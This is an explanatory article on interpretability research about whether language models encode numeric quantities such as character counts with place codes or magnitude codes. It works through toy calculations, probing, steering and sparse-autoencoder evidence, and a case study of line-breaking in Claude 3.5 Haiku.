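# What determines whether a neural network encodes a quantity by place or by magnitude

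## Two ways to encode a quantity

A neural network represents the quantities it tracks, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text, the nesting depth of a bracket, or the size of the number 480, as lists of numbers. It can do this in more than one way. In a *magnitude code*, activity along one direction rises or falls steadily with the value. In a *place code*, each unit responds most to one value or a narrow range of values, so which units are active indicates the value, like the lamps above a lift door that light up floor by floor. Both ideas come from neuroscience, where Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, called the choice between them a key debate about how the brain represents number.

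A language model learns its code for a quantity during training, and different training runs, or different parts of one model, can end up with different codes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined 17 open models and found both kinds of neuron for number. The activity of some rises or falls steadily as the number increases, while the activity of others peaks at an intermediate value. Why a quantity gets one code rather than the other is an open question.

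### Transformers and the tools for looking inside them

Most of the networks relevant to this question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's *embedding*, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path through these layers as a *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its number of dimensions is the model's *width*, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

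Each layer contains neurons, which compute on one token position at a time, and *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head weights the information from each earlier position using the dot product of a vector from the current position and a vector from the earlier one. A quantity such as a character count depends on many tokens, so attention heads have to help compute it.

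The simplest way to find out how these vectors encode a quantity is to plot a unit's average activity against the value, which gives the unit's *tuning curve*. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many studies look at *sparse features* instead. These are directions that a second network finds by learning to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the set is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the model's width.

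A *linear probe* is a linear model that researchers train to predict the quantity from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the network may not use it. Researchers can also average the activation vectors for each value. The path these averages trace as the value increases is the *value curve*. Its *principal components* are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variance each one captures, and the number needed to capture most of the variance roughly measures how much the curve bends.

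### The same ten values in both codes

Take the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The magnitude code multiplies a fixed vector w by the value:

h(n) = n·w

The place code uses a set of units, each with a bump-shaped tuning curve around its own preferred value c_i:

f_i(n) = exp(−(n − c_i)² / 2s²)

Here s sets how wide the bumps are. Let w be the two-dimensional vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the place code have ten units with preferred values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, all with s = 1. To two decimals, the vectors for 3, 4 and 9 are these:

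| Value | Magnitude code | Place code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61, 0.14, 0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | (0.01, 0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61, 0.14, 0.01, 0, 0, 0) |
| 9 | (5.4, 7.2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61) |

The magnitude vectors get longer as the value grows and all point the same way. The place vectors keep nearly the same length, and the hump of activity moves along the list. The codes also differ in how far apart they put pairs of values. Starting from 3:

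| From 3 to | Distance, magnitude code | Distance, place code | Cosine similarity, place code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.78 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.88 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.88 | 0.00 |

In the magnitude code, 9 is six times as far from 3 as 4 is. In the place code, 9 is about twice as far from 3 as 4 is, and no farther than 8 is. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain the general pattern. When every unit's activity only rises or only falls with the value, distance keeps growing as two values move apart. When each unit's activity instead peaks at one value and falls off on either side, distance stops growing once the two values activate separate sets of units. A place code therefore separates neighboring values well, but puts values five apart and values six apart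 at almost the same distance.

The last column gives cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. In the place code it drops quickly, roughly as exp(−d²/4s²) for values that differ by d. In the magnitude code it is 1 for every pair. Each transformer layer first rescales the residual stream to a standard length, which would make all ten magnitude vectors identical. A model can avoid this by adding a constant vector that points in another direction, so that the ten values differ in angle as well as length. These angles can span at most half a turn, however large the values get, because the vectors' endpoints lie on a straight ray.

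### Codes in between

A place code becomes a magnitude code when its bumps widen and their preferred values move well outside the range. When the width s is close to zero, each unit responds to exactly one value, so the ten vectors are perpendicular to one another and the value curve needs nine principal components, each with 11% of the variance. When s is much larger than the whole range, the curve flattens into a shallow arc, with 84% of the variance in the first component and the rest in the second. It still bends because the units in the middle reach their peak inside the range. If the preferred values also move well beyond 1 and 10, only one side of each bump lies within the range, so each unit's response either rises throughout or falls throughout, and the arc straightens into a line.

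Kriegeskorte and Wei calculate that doubling the width of the bumps, with the noise held constant, halves the Fisher information, a measure of how well a code separates a value from its immediate neighbors. Narrow bumps preserve more of this information but spread the curve over many dimensions. A trained network can fall between these extremes, with a curve that bends through a handful of dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) argue that giving each value of a many-valued count its own dimension is wasteful, while a single dimension is not expressive enough. In the case they study, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku encodes the character count by place, with overlapping bumps and a curve that spans a handful of dimensions.

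In the example, the ten coordinates line up with the ten bumps. Real models lack this alignment because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Rotating the ten place vectors would turn each coordinate into a mixture of bumps, possibly with no clear peak, but would preserve every distance in the table. So a place code in the residual stream has to show up in the tuning curves of sparse features or in the shape of the value curve. A successful linear probe doesn't rule out a place code. The ten place vectors are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of their coordinates returns n exactly, as it does for the magnitude code.

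### Periodic codes

Numbers often bring a third code with them. In a *periodic code*, activity repeats at a fixed interval of the value. The simplest version uses two dimensions and places the value on a circle:

p(n) = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

With a period of T = 5, the values 4 and 9 get the same vector, (0.31, −0.95), while 3 gets (−0.81, −0.59), so values that are far apart on the number line can have more similar vectors than values that are close together. A period of 10 encodes the last digit of a number, and a period of 2 encodes whether it is odd or even.

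A periodic code with a short period cannot give the size of a number, so it tends to appear alongside other codes. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that models use components that vary slowly with the number to approximate the size of a sum, and components that vary quickly to determine properties such as whether the sum is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modeled the numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models as a straight line plus four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line is a magnitude code and the circles are periodic codes for the same number, all held in the same vector. Because a model can hold more than one code for a quantity, finding a magnitude code does not show that it is the only one.

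### What might push a model toward one code

The task a model is trained on may influence which code it learns. Chen and Verguts note that a magnitude code suits judgments of larger and smaller, while a place code is more efficient for judging whether two numbers are the same. The ten-value example shows why this could carry over to transformers. In the magnitude code, the sign along w of the difference between two vectors shows which value is larger. To find a match, an attention head uses dot products. In the place code, the dot product of 3 with itself is 1.77, with 4 it is 1.38, and with 9 it is nearly zero, so the match scores highest. In the magnitude code, the same three products are 9, 12 and 27, so the largest number scores highest whether or not it matches.

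The range of values and the precision the task demands could matter as much. On a line, neighboring values must be some minimum distance apart to be distinguishable, so a hundred values need a hundred steps. Gurnee and colleagues note that either the vectors for large values become enormous or neighboring values become hard to tell apart. A curve in several dimensions avoids this problem because it can bend, which keeps neighboring values apart without making the vectors enormous. The problem is much smaller for a quantity that has only a few values or that the model needs only roughly.

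However, bending the curve takes up dimensions that the model also uses to represent everything else. Elhage and colleagues note that a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and they expect strong competition for space in the residual stream. A narrow model might therefore use wider bumps or a straighter curve than a wide model does on the same task.

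The training text may partly determine how a model arranges numbers, even before any task calls for counting or comparing. If neighboring numbers appear in similar contexts, training to predict the next token favors representing them close together. How often each number appears could also affect the spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tests whether the statistics of the data alone can produce *log compression*, in which pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 10 to 20.

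The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects how a network encodes a number. If 480 is a single token, its embedding can encode the whole value, but if the tokenizer splits it into three digits, later layers have to combine them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found that in models trained only on addition, the tokenizer determined whether periodic structure emerged.

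Architecture and chance complicate all of these comparisons. Fu and colleagues gave the same text to several kinds of network and found that some arranged numbers cleanly by remainder, while an older recurrent design did not. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the training settings and starting weights led small transformers to qualitatively different solutions for the same arithmetic task. A difference between two single training runs is therefore weak evidence for any cause. The code might also change between layers or during training, in which case the answer for a given model depends on the layer and the stage of training.

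No published experiment has varied all these candidates in one setting. Fu and colleagues came closest in design. They varied the training data, the architecture and the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) in models of about 300 million parameters, and the tokenizer in their addition models. But they measured periodic structure, not whether the models used a place code or a magnitude code. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for place-like features for four ordered variables in three open models, and the results differed between variables. Two of those variables, bracket depth and the size of a number, differ in range, frequency, tokenization and what the model needs them for, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

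## How the method of measurement can decide the answer

Researchers have to establish which code a network uses before they can ask why, and an analysis that seems reasonable can determine the result in advance. For example, Wu and colleagues audited 17 open models and found bell-shaped number neurons only after they changed the rule for picking neurons.

### Number neurons in 17 models

The models have 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues gave each one the prompt "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the neurons' activity at the number. They picked the neuron whose activity correlated best with n on some of the numbers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over five random splits. Every model had a strongly tuned neuron, with held-out correlations from 0.68 to 0.98.

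In every model, the neurons ranked highest by this linear correlation all rose or fell steadily with the value. The ten-value example from the previous section shows why. For the unit that prefers 10, activity rises all the way from 1 to 10, because the falling half of its bump lies above 10, and its correlation with the value is 0.74. For the unit that prefers 5, the correlation is −0.13. So a search for high correlations in a pure place code returns the units that prefer values at the two ends of the range, which look like magnitude units.

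Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fit them on held-out numbers. A quadratic can be nearly straight or have a single hump, so a neuron could rank highly without its response rising steadily. Among the 30 best neurons in each model, they counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic's R² exceeded a straight line's by more than 0.15 and the peak lay between 5 and 36. The share of bell-shaped neurons now ranged from 0 to 43% across models.

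They also checked whether these neurons respond to the size of a number or just to particular digits. For each bell-shaped neuron, they correlated its tuning curve for numerals ("17") with its tuning curve for words ("seventeen").

| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of top 30 | Numeral–word correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
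| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

Randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models reach 0.30 to 0.51, so the correlations in the last column are less impressive than they look. Neurons with bell-shaped responses exceed the random ones by a large margin in Phi and a modest one in the smaller Mistral model. In these three families, they seem to carry some information about size regardless of format, while most of those in Qwen seem to depend on the numerals.

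When they looked beyond the top 30, Wu and colleagues found hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons in every model, including those with a zero in the table. The reason for the differences between families is unclear. The lack of instruction tuning in the Qwen models doesn't explain their results by itself, because Phi-4 had none either and its share is 27%. The two Gemma models also differ from each other as much as many of the families do.

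The quadratic ranking has its own bias toward wide bumps. Over the range 1 to 40, the best quadratic explains about 89% of the variance of a bump centered in the middle with width s = 8, but only about 25% if s = 2. A sharply tuned neuron would therefore rank low, and the shares in the table could leave out the neurons most like a textbook place code.

A study that sorts units by the value they respond to most can mistake one code for the other at the ends of the tested range. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) tested the numbers 1 to 10 and reports that more units in its recurrent network responded most to 1 or 10 than to the numbers in between. Some of these units may encode number by place, with a peaked response that the range cuts off. But a unit whose activity rises steadily also responds most to 10, so a mixture of both codes would also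 produce more units at the ends. Testing numbers above 10 would separate the two, since a peaked response would fall again.

### Why linear probes succeed on both codes

In the ten-value place code, suppose a linear probe weights each unit by its preferred value divided by 2.51, the total activity for values away from the ends. For the value 5, it returns

(3 × 0.14 + 4 × 0.61 + 5 × 1 + 6 × 0.61 + 7 × 0.14) / 2.51 ≈ 5

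The units below 5 balance those above it. With these weights, the probe is accurate to within 0.02 for every value from 2 to 7. It fails at the top of the range, where it outputs 6.6 for 10, because no units above 10 balance the ones below. Fitting the weights to the data removes this error.

With ten weights, a probe can fit ten values exactly in either code, and testing it on held-out values doesn't separate the codes either. Suppose we fit the probe only to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, using the smallest weights that get those five right. In the place code, it then reads 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1.9, 4.1, 5.7 and 8.8, for an R² of 0.97. In the magnitude code, the R² is 1, but real activations are noisy, so nobody could infer a place code from such a small difference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean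 the model represents the count along a single line.

A value outside the fitted range is more informative. For a true value of 10, the same probe outputs 10 from the magnitude code but 6.1 from the place code, because the fit does not determine how the pattern of bumps continues past 9. Researchers can run this test by fitting a probe to small values and scoring it on large ones.

### Principal components and distances

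If one principal component explains nearly all the variance of the value curve, the curve is close to a straight line, which is good evidence for a magnitude code. Variance spread over several components does not establish a place code, because the curve can bend without any unit having a peak.

In one code with ten units, unit i switches on when the value reaches i and stays on for all higher values, so 3 is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). No unit's activity falls as the value rises, and the activities sum to the value. Chen and Verguts call this summation coding, and it counts as a magnitude code. But each increase of one switches on a different unit, so it moves the activity vector in a new direction. The table compares this code with the two from the ten-value example.

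| Measurement | Straight magnitude code | Staircase magnitude code | Place code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Distance from 3 to 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| Distance from 3 to 9 | 6 | 2.45 | 1.88 |
| Cosine similarity of 3 and 9 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The staircase needs more components than the place code does, and plots of those components would also be misleading. The first component rises steadily with the value, the second turns back once, the third turns back twice, and so on, so a three-dimensional plot shows a twisting curve even though no unit's response ever turns back. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn more generally in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that the method picks out directions of high variance, which need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

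Distances between the vectors distinguish the codes better. A similarity matrix lists the distance or cosine similarity for every pair of values. A place code produces a band along the diagonal, with neighbors similar and all other pairs equally dissimilar, while in the staircase code similarity fades gradually. For the straight magnitude code, the cosine similarities depend on whether we first subtract the average of the ten vectors. They are all 1 if we don't, but if we do, they are 1 for pairs on the same side of 5.5 and −1 for pairs on opposite sides.

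Distances also allow a stricter test. If every unit only rises or only falls, then its change from 3 to 8 and its change from 8 to 9 have the same sign, and the square of their sum is at least the sum of their squares. Adding over all units gives

d(3, 9)² ≥ d(3, 8)² + d(8, 9)²

The staircase meets this condition exactly, since 6 = 5 + 1. The place code violates it, with 3.53 on the left and 4.31 on the right. Rotation preserves distances, so if a code violates the condition, no choice of axes would make every unit monotone. This makes the test useful in the residual stream. Passing the test does not show that the units are monotone, because a rotation can give monotone units peaks without changing any distance.

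No measure built on distances can detect how single units are tuned. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that the popular measures for comparing two networks, including representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment, have this limit because they ignore rotations.

Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that distances between activations reflect how well a reader of the code could tell two values apart only if the activations are first rescaled to make the noise equal in all directions. Averaging removes the noise, so two values can look well separated even when their individual activations overlap. Tests of log compression, such as the one in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compare distances, and different rules can fit the same distances almost equally well. In the robot's network, a linear rule had an R² of 0.85 and a rule based on ratios had 0.84.

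### Changing the activations

Probes, components and distances describe a network's activity without showing that the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. They can delete a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, by setting the activity along it to zero, or they can replace the average vector for one value with the average for another. Gurnee and colleagues did both for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and changed when the model ends a line. Such experiments show that the model reads the count from that subspace. But they give little evidence about whether the count is encoded by place or by magnitude, because inserting the network's own vector for a value should work whether the values lie on a line or a curve.

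Inserting a vector that lies between the vectors for two values is more revealing. In the straight magnitude code, the point halfway between the vectors for 3 and 9 is the vector for 6. In the place code, the halfway point has two half-height humps, one at 3 and one at 9, and lies 0.94 from the vectors for 3 and 9 but 1.51 from the vector for 6. A network that reads a place code should therefore jump from 3 to 9, without passing through 6, as we move its activations along the straight line between the two vectors.

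Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the model's activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

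Along the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the intermediate values in order, but along the straight line it jumped between answers that aren't neighbors, and at times unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those the model produces without interference. When the quantity was age, the total deviation was 13.5 along the straight line and 5.2 along the curve.

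They then worked backward from the output, searching for activations that would make it change in the natural way. The paths they found lay closer to the curve than a straight line does. When the quantity was age, though, the match was loose, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

These results count against a straight magnitude code for ages, at least at layer 28 of 32, where the researchers intervened. That layer is close to the output, where the model has to favor one answer token over all the others. Keeping the answer tokens apart could make the representation curve there, even if earlier layers represent age along a straight line.

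The jump also has to be interpreted carefully, because straight-line steering distinguishes a line from any curve, not only from a place code. In the staircase code, the point halfway between 3 and 9 is equally far from every whole number from 3 to 9. A network reading that point might spread its answer over the whole range instead of jumping. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar spread in a language model whose prediction was steered from a bell-shaped distribution around 300 toward one around 700. Steering along a straight line had made the prediction much wider by the time its center reached 500, while steering along the curve kept its width.

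### Whether the dictionary makes the bumps

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, are trained with a penalty on feature activity. This penalty can make them split a smooth curve into several features, each responding to only part of the quantity's range. The tuning curves of these features look like the most direct evidence for a place code in the residual stream, but their shape may come from the penalty.

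For example, to represent points on a circle, the dictionary has to rebuild each one by adding positive multiples of its directions, and a common form of the penalty is proportional to the sum of those multiples. With four evenly spaced directions, the sum is 1 for a point that lies on one of them and 1.41 for a point halfway between two. The largest sum drops to 1.08 with eight directions and 1.01 with 24. Adding directions therefore lowers the penalty, and each direction is then active only over a short arc. Its activity plotted against position on the circle is a bump, even though the circle has no special positions and its two coordinates are smooth waves.

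In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from such a circle and got this result with 4, 8 and 24 features. Adding features could keep improving the loss until there were dozens on the circle. When the researchers also varied the points' distance from the center, the autoencoders no longer divided up the shape, and extra features soon stopped helping. The researchers could not say which case real activations resemble.

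A dictionary's settings also affect how it divides a curve, so the same curve can produce different tuning curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, and varied how many features could be active at once. At an intermediate setting, a small fixed group of features covered a whole shape. With more features active, the dictionary spread each shape over many redundant features.

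Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and plotted their features against calendar years. The features had smooth, overlapping tuning curves, some covering a decade and others repeating every ten years. None of the autoencoders compactly captured the underlying curves in the model's activations. *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024) similarly reports that sparse autoencoders divided a continuous space of images into local patches, while dense ones tended to preserve the similarities between images.

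A comparison in Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, suggests that dictionary size does not determine how finely features divide the character count. Gurnee and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes and found character-count features with very similar tuning curves in all of them, with bumps that widened at higher counts. If each dictionary had divided the range of counts as finely as its size allowed, the largest should have had the narrowest bumps. Some features did split, but along another variable. Three features covered roughly the same range of counts and differed in which line widths or distances from the line's end activated them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count can go no lower, anchors the features in the same places in each dictionary.

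The comparison rules out bumps whose number and width depend on the dictionary's size, but not bumps that come from the penalty, because all three dictionaries have one. The circle experiments show that extra features soon stop helping on some shapes, and dictionaries of every size could divide such a shape in the same way. Varying the penalty's strength would test this more directly than varying the dictionary's size.

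Even if the penalty creates the bumps, they carry some information about the curve. Values that lie along a single ray from the origin need only one direction, so splitting them gains nothing. A family of bumps therefore suggests that the values differ in direction, not just in length. The penalty can't explain the bell-shaped neurons in the 17-model audit, because Wu and colleagues recorded those directly, without a dictionary.

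### Measurements that would justify a label

A case for a place code should start from distances between averages, taken over varied prompts and corrected for noise. If these distances violate the inequality for monotone units by more than the error in the averages, some units must have peaks or troughs whatever axes we choose. The next step is to find units that peak inside the range, using a selection rule that allows both narrow and wide bumps. The peaks should stay at the same values when researchers extend the test to larger ones, and for sparse features they should also remain when the dictionary's size and penalty change. Steering halfway between two distant values should make the model act as if it had one of those two values, not the one in the middle.

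If a network uses a magnitude code, one component should account for nearly all the variance between the averages, and a probe fitted to small values should read large ones correctly. Steering along the straight line between two averages should move the model's answers through every value in between. A staircase code is also a magnitude code but would fail the component test, so failing that test is not enough to rule out a magnitude code without also checking distances and single units.

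A network that encodes the same quantity in several ways can pass some of the tests for place coding and some of the tests for magnitude coding. To check for this, researchers can remove the direction that a linear probe uses and repeat the measurements on what remains. If the network encodes the quantity only along a straight line, what remains should not vary with the quantity. If bumps or circles remain, researchers can delete them and leave the line in place to test whether the network also relies on them.

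## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model keeps a running count of the characters on the current line and encodes it by place. The researchers also give two reasons why encoding the count along a straight line would not work, so their study is a good test of the idea that range and precision determine the code.

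### The line-breaking task

A line ends when the next word would not fit on it. To predict the break, the model needs the number of characters on the line so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these directly. Tokens are arbitrary identifiers, so the model has to learn how many characters each one stands for and add them up. The text does not state the width either. Each earlier break shows only that the line fit within the width and that adding the next word would have exceeded it.

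In one test prompt with a limit of 50 characters, the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. In a matching prompt about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

Miscounting by one character can put a word on the wrong line. Suppose the word that has to move to the next line takes up six characters, including its space, so that it overshoots the limit by one to six characters. If these overshoots are equally likely, a model that undercounts by one character will leave the word on the wrong line about one time in six.

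Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at a fixed maximum width, using widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. Its count therefore has to cover about 150 values, and the model places breaks best if it can tell each value from the next.

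### Ten features and a curve in six dimensions

The linear probe's R² of 0.985, measured after layer 1, is compatible with either a place code or a magnitude code, so Gurnee and colleagues looked at sparse features. They averaged the activity of each feature in a dictionary of 10 million at every count, and found ten whose activity varied strongly and smoothly with the count. Each feature's activity peaks over its own range of counts, and two features are usually active at any given count.

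The bumps get wider as the count rises, so the features separate 20 from 25 more sharply than 120 from 125. The task doesn't require this loss of precision, since a word that is one character too long has to move to the next line whether the line is 20 characters wide or 140. The bumps may widen because high counts are rarer in text, as only wide lines reach them, because errors in adding up token lengths accumulate along the line, or both.

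Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each of the 150 counts. The averages trace a smooth curve, and six principal components explain 95% of their variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components. The researchers got nearly the same curve when they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, so the features and the curve describe the same code. The rebuilt curve has slight kinks where it passes the features' directions.

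The model uses these directions. The researchers deleted them from one early layer and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere.

They also altered the count in the aluminum prompt, in three adjacent early layers. They subtracted the average vector for 42 at the word "called" and added the average for another count. They inserted a count six lower at the word before it, to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector was enough to control whether the model broke the line.

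### How attention heads find the end of the line

The model stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it, using another family of bump-shaped features. To determine how much room is left, an attention head has to compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier break. It multiplies each of the two vectors by a different learned matrix, then takes the dot product of the results.

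Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width and compared the probes' directions before and after applying these matrices. In the residual stream, the direction for count i is most similar to the direction for width i, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. After applying the matrices of one such head, which they call a boundary head, the highest similarity is close to 1, and the best match for count i is a width slightly larger than i. In effect, the matrices rotate one curve along the other. The head attends strongly to the line break when the count is a little below the width, whatever the width.

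The first boundary head alone leaves some distances ambiguous, giving similar outputs with 5 characters remaining and with 17. Other heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, so each one's output changes most over a different range of distances. The summed outputs of three heads space the numbers of characters remaining evenly along a new curve. Deleting the plane that holds most of this curve damaged the prediction of line breaks and, again, little else.

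Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct makes the same kind of comparison. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it for sentences with a set number of words, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the requested length. One head's output is largest early in the sentence, another's grows in the middle, and the third's peaks just before the end.

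The same heads work when the prompt doesn't include an explicit length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length followed by a third. The model stores the length of a finished string at its closing mark. When the researchers replaced the vectors at those marks with ones from prompts with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. For lengths from 5 to 49 characters, the representations of stored lengths and current positions lie on similar curves. In two of the three heads, the representation of each position is most similar to that of the same length. In the other head, the match is skewed toward longer lengths.

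Dunefsky and colleagues then searched a large collection of ordinary text for places where the output of these heads signals an approaching end. They found the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes, DNA sequences and the cells of text tables. So this way of comparing a position with a length is not limited to line breaking or to Claude. These results also fit the idea that a place code suits matching tasks, because in each case the model has to recognize when a count reaches a target. But something other than matching may produce the curve, since Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for the row and column numbers of large tables and don't report that the model compares these numbers with a target.

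### Whether a line has enough resolution

Gurnee and colleagues first argue against a straight line on the basis of resolution, because a line needs either enormous vectors or very small steps between counts to represent 150 counts.

A line does not in itself make the counts unreadable. Let x be the position on the line, and give each candidate count n the score

n·x − n²/2

This linear readout gives each candidate count n a score of nx − n²/2, so the count nearest to x always scores highest. At x = 42, the count 42 scores 882, while 41 and 43 both score 881.5. The readout identifies all 150 counts correctly as long as noise moves x by less than half a step.

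The difficulty with a line is its small steps. If the longest vector has length 1, neighboring counts are 1/150, or 0.0067, apart. Centering the line on zero, so that it runs from −1 to 1, doubles the distance. A curve can separate neighboring counts much further. If we place each count on three circles at once, with periods of 200, 100 and 67 characters, and scale the resulting six-dimensional vector to length 1, neighboring counts are 0.068 apart, ten times as far as on the uncentered line, and distant counts stay well separated.

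Normalization makes counts on a straight line even harder to distinguish, because it keeps only the directions of the vectors, which span at most half a turn. Divided evenly, half a turn would give each step 1.2°, but equal steps along a straight line cover unequal angles. If the line is closest to the origin at the middle of the range, ten steps away, the counts 75 and 76 are 5.7° apart as seen from the origin, but 149 and 150 are only 0.1° apart.

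*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) measures what such an arc costs in a trained counting model. The margin by which the readout prefers the right count to its neighbor is roughly

‖w‖ · √d · Δ² / 2

where ‖w‖ is the length of the readout vector for that count, d is the width of the model and Δ is the angle between neighboring counts. The angle enters as a square, so with twice as many counts on the same arc, the readout vectors have to be four times as long to keep the margin. The trained model turned fastest in the middle of its range, like the line in the example, and compensated with longer readout vectors where the counts were crowded.

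Three models that output the count as a single number were all correct after rounding for ranges up to 300, so a network can learn to separate 300 counts on an arc. The norms of their readout vectors ran from 1,300 to 760,000, partly because training kept shrinking the arc after the rounded answers were correct. Long readout vectors would be a bigger problem in a general language model, because the vector that holds the count also carries a lot of other information, and they amplify any of it that overlaps with the count.

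The measured precision of Claude's count is harder to reconcile with the argument. Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier with one probe for each of the 150 counts, and after layer 1 its root mean squared error was 5 characters. The single linear probe's R² of 0.985 corresponds to an error of 5.3 characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. So at this depth one direction gives the count about as precisely as 150 probes do, and neither reliably separates neighboring counts.

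Part of that error probably arises while the model adds up token lengths, and no way of encoding the count could remove it. Later layers also make the count more precise, so finer resolution may help there. But in the early layers where the ten features appear, the curve does not have the single-character precision that the argument assumes.

### Whether attention heads need a curve

The second argument is that if the count and the width are each a single number, the dot product in an attention head just multiplies them. With 45 characters on the line, the score is 45 × 50 = 2,250 for a width of 50, when the line is almost full, and 45 × 150 = 6,750 for a width of 150, although 105 characters remain. The score rises with either number and has no natural threshold.

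On a circle, one matrix can move every count forward by the same amount. If the period is 200, a rotation of 9° adds 5 to each count, so 45 lines up with a width of 50 and 145 with a width of 150. For a count i and a width w, the dot product is then

cos(2π(w − i − 5) / 200)

which is highest when exactly five characters remain. The peak is blunt, because ten characters away from it the score has only fallen from 1 to 0.95. With the three circles of the earlier example, rotated by matching amounts, it falls to 0.78. Extra dimensions therefore help the head as well as the readout.

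Yet a head can compare two straight magnitude codes if the vectors also contain a constant, which a residual stream can easily supply. Let the head's matrices extract (i, 1) from the current token and (1, −w) from the line break. Their dot product is

i·1 + 1·(−w) = i − w

This gives −5 for the 50-character line and −105 for the 150-character line. The count never exceeds the width in correctly wrapped text, so a score that rises until the line is full is enough to signal that the end is near. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, could provide the threshold. Several heads with different thresholds would produce a staircase code for the number of characters remaining.

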